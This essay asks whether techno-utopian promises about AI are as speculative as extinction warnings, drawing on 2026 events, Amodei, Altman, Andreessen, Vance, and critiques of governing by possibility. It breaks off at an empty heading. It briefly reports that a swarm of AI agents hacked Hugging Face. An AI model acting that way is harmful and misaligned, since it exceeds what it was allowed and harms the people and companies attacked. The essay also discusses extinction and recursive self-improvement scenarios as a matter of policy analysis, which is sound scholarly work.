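# Are utopian promises about AI as speculative as warnings of extinction?

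## Promises, warnings and governing by possibility

Much of the public argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns events that have not happened. An extinction warning is a claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, offered as a reason to restrict or slow the technology. A techno-utopian promise is a claim that advanced AI will or could bring vast benefits, such as an end to disease or material abundance, offered as a reason to fund AI, speed it up or deregulate it. Both are speculative, meaning they go beyond the available evidence. Some claims are more speculative than others, and a speculative claim may still turn out to be true.

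Governing by possibility, or possibilistic governance, means acting on a future because it could happen, without estimating how likely it is. Many of its critics have focused on security policy. They object when states restrict people's liberty to prevent disasters that officials can imagine but cannot show to be likely. Some now make the same objection to extinction warnings. But people also invest money and relax rules because of imagined benefits, and the objection should apply there too, unless those benefits differ in some relevant way.

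Most of these claims concern AI that has not yet been built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) found some that ranged from human-level ability to superiority in every area of cognition, and others that covered only economically relevant tasks. Demis Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and later its chair, proposes a demanding test. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he would give a system only the science known before 1901 and see whether it could derive Einstein's 1905 papers unaided. Superintelligence, which remains theoretical, is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work.

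### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), publicly backed him. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

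Both men were talking about future AI. In a follow-up reported in the International Business Times article *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*, Hubinger called the risk from current models "low". He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now".

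In an October 2026 essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that both boosters (who expect great things of AI) and doomers (who expect catastrophe) proclaim the technology's power. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a similar argument. In the newsletter *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) repeated a line from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, that the camps are "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both camps believe AI's development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial. In an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender named a commercial motive, saying that the story leaves the public thinking that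 the companies own a supertechnology and that people had better buy soon.

The charge of salesmanship has some basis. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing" as both companies approached stock-market listings. But the charge fits Coxon badly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reported his statement that he had left Anthropic after four months, when shares vest only after six. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that talk of extinction invites hearings and pauses, which hurt the companies' revenue and their listings, though it conceded that whistleblowing can be good for a career. A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove a claim false, but it is a reason to check it, whether the claim comes from a chief executive who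 promises cures or an employee who predicts disaster.

Bender's comparison is also narrower than it sounds. The "same coin" is a set of beliefs that boosters and doomers share, but two groups can share beliefs without having equally good evidence for their predictions. In the passage that the newsletter quotes, Bender and Hanna call the evidence thin or even nonexistent for the doomers' scenarios in particular.

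Not all sceptics of the industry shared her view. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. But he found Coxon's first-hand account of the thinking at the two laboratories plausible and disconcerting, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Others pointed to what had already happened. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* based its case on the summer's incidents, above all one in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

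### One promise and one warning

Lindsay quotes people who make each kind of claim. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein structures, foresees "an era of radical abundance, a kind of golden era", in which AGI cures terrible diseases, lengthens lives and finds new sources of energy, and humans go on to colonize the galaxy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American researcher who is the best-known doomer, writes that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs.

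Hassabis speaks conditionally ("if that all happens"), while Yudkowsky names the outcome he considers most likely, and neither statement includes a probability. Where people on either side do give numbers, the numbers measure different things. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% and expected a golden age of discovery within 10 to 15 years. His 50% is the chance that AGI arrives, not the chance that it then brings the cures and cheap energy. Hubinger's figure is for the catastrophe itself, so it already accounts for the chances that superintelligence arrives and that people fail to control it.

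Hassabis's promise also depends on inventions that nobody had made when he spoke. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, such as better memory and continual learning. 程 reports that by October he expected AGI within two to three years. In the same interview he rejected the choice between an AI that destroys the world and an AI that creates utopia. He also opposed regulating something people do not yet fully understand, arguing that bad regulation does more harm than none. Coxon drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of understanding, asking AI researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

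### Risk, uncertainty and bare possibility

The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities. A fair die lands on six one time in six, and a life insurer can use a mortality table to estimate how many of its 40-year-old customers will die within the year. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can name the possible outcomes but does not know their probabilities, as when a firm launches a product unlike any before it.

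Someone who acts on possibility alone takes the fact that an outcome could occur as reason enough, without estimating how likely it is. This person has claimed only that the probability is greater than zero, which is as true of one chance in ten as of one in ten billion. Lindsay makes fun of how weak this claim is by remarking that quantum mechanics leaves a small chance that the planet could spontaneously turn into a giant baby.

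Governing by possibility is only one way to act under uncertainty, and a government that lacks probabilities can choose others. It can work with rough ranges, pay for research, or look for measures that do tolerably well whatever happens. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has analysed how mere possibilities may enter such decisions.

In *The Politics of Possibility*, the political geographer Louise Amoore (2013) traces how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, counter-terrorism authorities came to respond to "low probability, high consequence" events as possibilities, however improbable. One of her cases is a designer of algorithms for detecting casino and insurance fraud who became a resource for homeland security. Casinos and insurers meet fraud often enough to count it, so they can estimate how many honest customers a suspicious pattern will catch by mistake. That is close to risk in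 Knight's sense. Attacks on the scale of 2001 are too rare to support such an estimate for terrorists. The software still produces matches, but a match now means only that a traveller might be dangerous. Even a trusted traveller who has submitted to an iris scan can become "a person of national security interest". Amoore also criticises the effects of this way of governing on political accountability.

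Hubinger's estimate is harder to classify. He gave a number, so he claimed more than a bare possibility. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Big Technology called the risk "completely unquantifiable", and Talking Points Memo complained that people at AI labs have no framework for assigning such probabilities.

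These objections hold if 10% is a frequency, like the insurer's. But a probability can also express a degree of belief, which a person reveals by taking or refusing a bet, and people hold degrees of belief about events that have never occurred. A government that refuses to use any number must still judge how large the danger is, since doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small enough to ignore.

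Hubinger's figure is hard to test against experience. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 20% still thinks survival is more likely, so survival in 2036 would be only weak evidence against the estimate. Hassabis's 50% chance of AGI by 2030 is a little easier to check, provided that people agree by then on what counts as AGI.

### How scholars study threats and hopes

Critical security studies examines how people come to treat something as a threat, who gains power when they do, and whom the resulting measures leave unprotected. One of its central concepts is securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. In the standard account, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave in 1998, a speaker declares that the survival of something valuable is at stake, and the attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts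 the claim. Lindsay uses the word more loosely to mean the hyping of a technology by people with an incentive to hype it. The 1998 theory does not require exaggeration, since a speaker can securitize a real danger as well as an invented one.

A researcher who applied the concept to AI might ask why Coxon's audience accepted him as an authority, and which measures began to look reasonable as the alarm grew. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, would let Congress switch off AI models that threaten the public. The same device can also be used to justify moving faster, because caution looks dangerous if losing the AI race threatens the nation's survival. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters, in a remark Salon quoted alongside his argument that reining in AI would help China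 get ahead.

For hopes, the usual concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, from the social study of science and technology. Sheila Jasanoff uses the term for a shared, institutionally backed vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. She and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. "Radical abundance" is an imaginary only to the extent that companies, investors and ministries share it and plan by it, so one executive's hope for it would not qualify. A researcher cannot use either concept to determine whether the threat is real or the hope attainable.

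### Questions with separate answers

Asking whether promises are "as speculative" as warnings combines three questions: how far each claim goes beyond its evidence, whether the same objections apply to a government or an investor who acts on it, and whether scholars examine promises as closely as warnings.

Salon dismissed the extinction scenarios as "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals" and the cancer-free utopia as fantasy for now, but it thought armies of self-replicating drones much less fantastical than the utopia. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes that such fears require many assumptions. He claims to need only the premise that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, so that at some point one of them passes human intelligence. Even if he is right, it takes a further argument to get from superhuman intelligence to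 extinction and a different one to get to abundance, and the two need not be equally good.

If the evidence for utopian promises about AI and warnings of extinction were equally thin, acting on them could still call for different rules. Nobody can reverse an extinction, whereas a society that delays a cure can still develop it later, though patients would die in the meantime. Even if the evidence for one claim were much stronger, a critic of governing by possibility could still object to anyone who acted on either claim without estimating its likelihood.

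Scholars may not direct their attention according to the evidence or the stakes. People who study security will tend to find more to work on in a warning than in a promise, so they might publish more criticism of warnings even if the warnings had better evidence. But Lindsay, who works on security and puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at approximately zero, wrote that dreams of paradise and nightmares of apocalypse are both useful for selling AI products and policies.

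## How promised benefits are used to justify investment and lighter rules

A promise about AI can change what companies and governments do long before anyone knows whether it is true. Investors put in money, officials write the promise into their plans, and eventually the people who made it are expected to deliver. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study this process, looking mainly at what people do because of a forecast, whether or not it proves accurate.

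### From promise to commitment

Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, has described since the 1990s how promises turn into requirements. A group of engineers claims that a new technique will work and asks for support. If a sponsor believes them, it funds the work and protects it for some years from having to make a profit, and the engineers agree to targets in return. Suppliers, universities and rival firms notice the money and plan around the technique. By then, anyone who wants to stop has to justify the decision to all of them. The engineers now have to produce results, when at first they only needed a plausible claim, and if they fall short they may ask for more time by making a new promise.

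OpenAI's funding largely followed this pattern, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). In 2018 the company declared its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, partly to fund the pursuit of AGI. In April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, then the largest ever for a private technology start-up, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft also reportedly agreed on a financial measure of AGI, which their contract would treat as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

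Stopping the AI build-out gets more expensive as companies spend more on data centres. Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed, will need customers for its computing power whether or not AGI arrives.

The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues that when nobody can calculate the odds, investors rely on what he calls fictional expectations. They picture a future and act as if it will happen. Their expectations may prove true, and investors can help make them true, since companies will build more chips and power plants if enough people expect demand for AI. But investment can't guarantee the promised benefits, because investors can pay for a laboratory and still not get a drug that works.

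Vague promises seem to last longer than precise ones. Drawing on work by van Lente and two colleagues, Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts AGI with insulin, whose narrow purpose makes a failure harder to recover from. People who promise a machine that can do almost anything can switch to another use when one disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the result "deep hype", a long-running overpromise about the transformation of civilisation that people can hardly verify now. The term fits AGI only in part, because some of its promoters have given dates that anyone can check.

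Governments make such commitments too. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany in 2022. According to the summary in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and treated its uncertain future as a reason for leadership and state action. The governments' visions differed with their politics, cultures and economies. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such visions produce a self-reinforcing "lock-in", because governments then need returns on their investments and must fulfil their promises.

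A strategy document is good evidence of what a government wants people to expect, but weaker evidence that the government cannot change course. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, describes a large AI programme that the US government abandoned, the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money on it, hoping for new military capabilities and business opportunities and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. The programme missed its own goals and then ended. Lock-in therefore makes withdrawal harder but not impossible, although a billion dollars is much easier to write off than the investment in Stargate.

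### Andreessen, Amodei and Altman

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, claimed that more technology can solve any material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who chose the manifesto to represent the accelerationists (people who want AI to develop as fast as possible), describe its vision of intelligence, energy and abundance feeding one another until scarcity ends. Jones (2023) highlighted Andreessen's belief that the world's population could grow to 50 billion or more, and far beyond that once people settle other planets, though Andreessen set no date for any of this.

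His promise about AI in particular is that it "can save lives – if we let it". In the passage TechRadar quotes, he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He then claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

Andreessen's accusation assumes, without saying so, that the AI in question would have saved those people, that the rule delayed it, and that the rule prevented fewer deaths than it caused. He offers no estimate for any of these. He uses the promise to oppose regulation in general, which would cover a rule about clinical software as much as one about superintelligence.

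Meyer (2023) rejected Andreessen's account of his manifesto in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The reviewer at 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. That criticism is fair to the manifesto's opening, where Andreessen complains that "we are being lied to" about technology. It is weaker against the passage on saved lives, where he makes a definite claim that somebody could try to measure. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), who are business partners, discussed gentler benefits in a podcast, such as a better quality of life and support for marginalised communities.

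In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a much more detailed promise in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that extra intelligence adds little where the bottleneck is something else, such as the speed at which cells grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal limits or physical limits.

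Amodei thinks powerful AI would add a great deal to biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same ones repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei infers that talent is scarcer than experiments, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that anyone could fit a century into one year, since scientists must still repeat experiments and wait for the results.

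The benefits he listed include prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He wrote that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" or much later. On an aggressive timetable, everything on his list would be achieved between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after the essay. He called his forecasts guesses and admitted that the list did not rest on "any rigorous methodology".

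Amodei's promise of cures could come true under rules fairly close to the present ones. He does complain about clinical trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. But he attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, whose small effects researchers can detect only in very large studies. If AI produced drugs that worked very well, he expects trials would take about a year, which he considers compatible with his timetable.

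He usually talks about risks because he thinks people can do much to change them, whereas market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway unless something goes badly wrong. He later wrote a companion essay on the dangers of AI, and the blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with his earlier statements. Other people could still use his forecast to justify policies he did not propose. The AI Now Institute suggests that someone who expects AGI to make the kind of discoveries he describes might conclude that the US government no longer needs to fund science.

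In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both, and good governance, he wrote that people "can theoretically have anything else". He thought systems that can work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. By 2035, he speculated, people might have solved high-energy physics and begun to colonise space. He expected the cost of intelligence to eventually approach that of the electricity it uses, and described "intelligence too cheap to meter" as well within grasp. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had promised that electricity would become too cheap to meter.

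Altman proposes that people solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country. He leaves it to society to set "broad bounds" on what users may do. He also describes a "flywheel" already in motion, in which the economic value of AI pays for more infrastructure, which runs more powerful AI. This is close to the sociologists' account of how expectations build on themselves, but he presents it as good news.

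He has since begun looking even further ahead. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about "the next thing" after superintelligent AI. Nobody had yet delivered the abundance he expected superintelligence to bring.

All three men expect enormous benefits, but they disagree about what to do. Andreessen opposes any deceleration, Altman puts alignment ahead of wide access, and Amodei argues for attention to risk because he says risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. They differ over whether haste or failure is the bigger threat to the benefits. Even a reader who accepted all their forecasts would have to settle that question before drawing conclusions about regulation.

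### Vance in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance used AI's promised benefits to make the Trump administration's case for lighter regulation. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he expected "countless revolutionary applications" in areas including job creation, national security, healthcare and free expression, and said AI would make Americans "more productive, more prosperous and more free". He did not name a disease that AI would cure or say when prosperity would rise. He did give a year for spending, citing an estimate that AI would attract roughly $700 billion in 2028, and he thought more than half would go to the United States.

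Vance was more specific about policy than about the benefits he promised. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions. His administration was preparing an AI action plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He urged other governments to follow the American model and objected that some were reportedly planning tighter rules for US technology companies.

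Part of his case concerned existing rules. He attributed America's large investments in research to its open regulatory environment, and he complained that the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, burdened small firms so heavily that some blocked European users. Economists can check claims like these against records of investment and compliance costs. But even if they measured the cost of a privacy law precisely, they would learn little about the cost of safety tests for a few very capable models. When he warned that regulation "could kill" the industry, he too was describing a possible disaster without estimating its likelihood.

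Vance also made a promise that conflicts with Altman's. In the same Roll Call transcript, he insisted that AI "will never replace human beings" and would help create jobs. Four months later, Altman expected "whole classes of jobs going away" and hoped that a richer world could afford new policies in response. A legislator might relax rules because of either forecast, but each would require a quite different plan for the labour market.

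Vance's speech quickly drew support. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of risk-averse European regulation and an embrace of "permissionless innovation", the view that developers should not need approval before trying something new. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and noted that Britain had recently renamed its AI Safety Institute. Richards also wrote that Vance's main points matched goals the Chamber already held. The speech showed both groups that the government shared those goals, and it gave them a promise to repeat when they asked for lighter rules.

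### The race with China

Vance also told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that opens The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The word "won" suggests a contest, and the argument that goes with it is a warning that a hostile country will gain dangerous power if the United States slows down. President Trump sees China as that country.

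Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* shows Vance accusing "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech. He added that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. These claims concern past events, so they are less speculative than a forecast about superintelligence. They support the measures he announced there, which were to block such efforts and safeguard American AI. Justifying lighter rules at home requires a further argument, because a country can guard its technology closely and also regulate it.

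The AI Now Institute argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both treated AI as a race, using investment, executive power and a reluctance to regulate to keep American companies ahead. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the RAND Corporation and others in military policy compare AGI to nuclear technology and warn of an arms race, although researchers still dispute whether and when anyone can build AGI.

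The promise of abundance and the warning about China often appear together, but they depend on different premises. The promise holds only if AI benefits people. The warning requires only that AI gives power to whoever controls it and that China might get it first, so someone who dismisses the promised cures could still accept it. And believing in the cures is not by itself a reason to beat China, since a cancer drug developed there would also work elsewhere.

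The two arguments also support different policies. A government that wants to spread the benefits has reason to share AI widely, and Altman wants no single country to hold too much of it. But a government trying to stay ahead has reason to restrict exports. Vance wanted America to be the "partner of choice" for other countries, yet he also wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips.

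Some critics say that extinction warnings also help those racing to build AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the warnings make AI seem all-powerful, which leads policymakers to conclude that they must keep it out of Chinese hands, and this has contributed to stricter export controls. The institute also claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. As one example, it cites OpenAI's 2015 founding statement, which described both the enormous benefits and the enormous damage that human-level AI could bring. OpenAI's founders did appeal to both, but other people have used extinction warnings to demand a halt. The institute would have to compare these effects to show that the warnings have sped up AI on balance, and the founding statement doesn't provide that comparison.

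### Spending and revenue

Vance cited $700 billion for 2028. Tom's Hardware soon reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that those four companies alone planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. The two totals are not quite comparable, because capital spending also covers some buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI.

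Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI has no well-defined business model or clear path to profit, and that venture capitalists back exaggerated claims about it without evidence that the promised transformation is achievable. This argument was easier to make about the AI industry as a whole in 2025 than it is now. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate had passed US$40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), and Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's above $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).

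A run rate projects a recent period's sales over a whole year, so it overstates the year's sales if they later fall. Even by the highest of these reports, the two companies' combined run rate was about $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the four larger firms planned to spend. The comparison is rough, because the four also have their own sales from AI, and a data centre earns money for years after its owner has paid for it. The four are responding partly to present demand, but their spending makes sense only if sales keep growing for a long time, and that growth has not happened yet.

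An investor may put money into AI because they expect companies to buy far more of it for writing software and answering customers, without believing that anyone will live to 150. High spending is therefore poor evidence that investors believe the grander promises. High revenue is also poor evidence that those promises are true, because customers who pay for a coding assistant have shown only that they value the assistant, not that AI is producing the promised medical and economic benefits.

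Governments need a justification beyond revenue when they ask the public to accept burdens such as higher emissions. According to the AI Now Institute, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change, so it is better to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. This would add emissions now in return for a solution from a system that does not exist. The institute observes that people who sold earlier technological fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem. Amodei tried to do this for biology, using the rate of past discoveries to argue for a faster one. The argument that the institute attributes to Schmidt includes no explanation of how AGI would reduce emissions.

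## Objections to acting on mere possibility, applied to warnings and promises

Schmidt's reported case for building data centres depends on something AGI might do. Critics have objected to acting on mere possibility for about twenty years. Many were writing about counter-terrorism or nanotechnology, and some considered only disasters. Their objections apply equally to promises about AI if their premises still hold when the imagined event is a benefit.

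### Claims that no evidence can refute

The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), argues that Western governments increasingly ask what could possibly go wrong instead of how likely it is. In February 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, was asked whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and he replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi found similar reasoning in a Greenpeace paper on environmental risks. He objects that people who argue this way can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of hidden danger, so nothing they learn would persuade them not to act.

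The objection is that a government acting on the mere possibility of disaster can't learn from experience that it was mistaken, and so never finds a reason to stop. A possible event may never happen, so nobody can show that a disaster was impossible, however long it fails to occur.

Some extinction warnings are hard to refute because they say only that something could happen. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) quotes Coxon's statement that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If everyone is alive in 2031, it may still be true that AI could have killed them. The claim that AI could end disease is just as hard to refute. Amodei took a bigger risk of being proved wrong by giving a timetable for his predicted cures, though it starts only when powerful AI arrives.

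Once people act on a claim, it can become even harder to test. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900. Furedi writes that governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and he considers the predicted collapse a delusion. But a programmer who worked on the repairs could reply that they prevented the trouble. An uneventful New Year fits both accounts, and telling them apart would require comparing organisations that repaired a lot with organisations that repaired little. A worldwide moratorium on AI would create a similar problem, because people would survive it whether or not the danger had been real. Promoters of AI, for their part, can blame regulators for the delay if the promised cures fail to arrive.

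The Rutgers University sociologist Lee Clarke defends thinking in possibilities. His *Worst Cases* (2005) rejects the usual view that it is irrational to worry about improbable disasters such as nuclear meltdowns. In an interview about the book, he pointed out that airline passengers know a crash is extremely unlikely, and also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both facts. People who buy life insurance do not expect to die that day, yet we call those who don't buy it irresponsible.

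These examples are weaker than they look, because airlines and insurers have excellent statistics. They support asking how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, which Furedi could accept. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke proposed his method as a complement to probability, one that stresses consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood". He needs such a method because large disasters are too rare to give a useful probability distribution. Chernobyl and the attacks of September 2001 are his better examples, since nobody knew how often such events happen. But he chose both in hindsight, and an unlimited number of other possibilities never came true.

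Some people also recommend thinking in possibilities as a way to pursue benefits. Cambridge Judge Business School advises entrepreneurs to focus on outliers rather than the average, and adds that the emotion in such thinking can lead to bold action. Grimes (2021), in *Inconceivable! Possibilistic thinking and the sociocognitive underpinnings of entrepreneurial responses*, discusses possibilistic thinking as a response to problems such as climate change and pandemics, where people are radically uncertain about the consequences of their present actions. This may be good advice for someone looking for a new idea, but it doesn't make the idea any easier to refute. The objection therefore applies fully to anyone, hopeful or fearful, whose only claim is that something could happen.

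### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised a habit he saw in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A speaker begins with an "if" about what scientists might learn to do and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. A development that looked improbable at the start of the sentence seems inevitable by the end. Nordmann thought this made far-fetched futures seem credible and wasted ethical concern, which he considered scarce. He criticised both supporters and opponents of the technologies for doing it.

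Most of Nordmann's examples are promises, and two closely resemble promises now made about AI. One was that if engineers could manufacture things molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, societies should prepare for global abundance. The other was that if science could extend life indefinitely, anyone who objected to the research would be guilty of something like murder. Nordmann accepts the honest version of the second argument, that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would face a question about murder. In the shortened version, people who merely doubt that the research will succeed become accomplices to murder, however remote success may be. Andreessen's claim about preventing life-saving AI, made 16 years later, has the same form.

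Nordmann describes several ways of losing the "if", one of which is to extend a curve. Patients who could not move had used a brain–computer interface to transmit 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits per minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to a workshop's minutes, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that a device for spelling out words by concentration is not an early stage of a device that transmits thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. Alexander's premise that AI models will keep getting more intelligent also extends a curve, and people who promise cures from superhuman AI need a similar premise.

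Another way is to reverse the burden of proof. Nordmann quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that anyone whose picture of 2050 left out human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". On Nordmann's reading, Bostrom treated the lack of proof that such AI is impossible as reason enough to consider its consequences. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

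Twenty years on, Bostrom's scenario looks much less remote. The reasoning Nordmann criticised was still poor, even if its conclusion turns out to be true. But his advice to concentrate on present technology would have discouraged ethicists from thinking about human-level AI when they had more time to do it. The molecular factories and the conquest of ageing, which he dismissed in the same article, have not arrived. People who try to exclude futures from discussion because they seem incredible will exclude some that should be discussed.

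Nobody can tell whether a scenario is too unlikely to discuss without first examining it, and examining it is speculation. If an outcome would be bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for it even when it is improbable. Nordmann accepts imagined futures as thought experiments, but an ethicist who wants to advise scientists before they build something needs more than that. The useful part of his criticism is the demand that speakers make clear their claims are conditional and give some reason to think the condition will be met.

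Yudkowsky's warning is conditional, because he says what will happen if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI. His moratorium is meant to prevent that, so he doesn't have to treat it as inevitable, but he does have to show that it is likely enough to justify a moratorium. A sponsor who funds AI research can also rely on a conditional claim, since one purpose of research is to find out whether something can be done. Schmidt's reported argument, however, depends on AGI finding a solution, because if people accept higher emissions and it never finds one, they have only made the climate worse.

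In 2009 Nordmann and the philosopher Arie Rip repeated the criticism in the journal *Nature Nanotechnology*. According to Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009), they thought speculative debates could make a technology look worse than it deserved, and that ethicists tended to play along with its promoters' grand visions. They wanted people to ask whether the promises were true. The objection applies directly to techno-utopian promises, because Nordmann originally made it against promises.

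### Exceptional powers and the people who hold them

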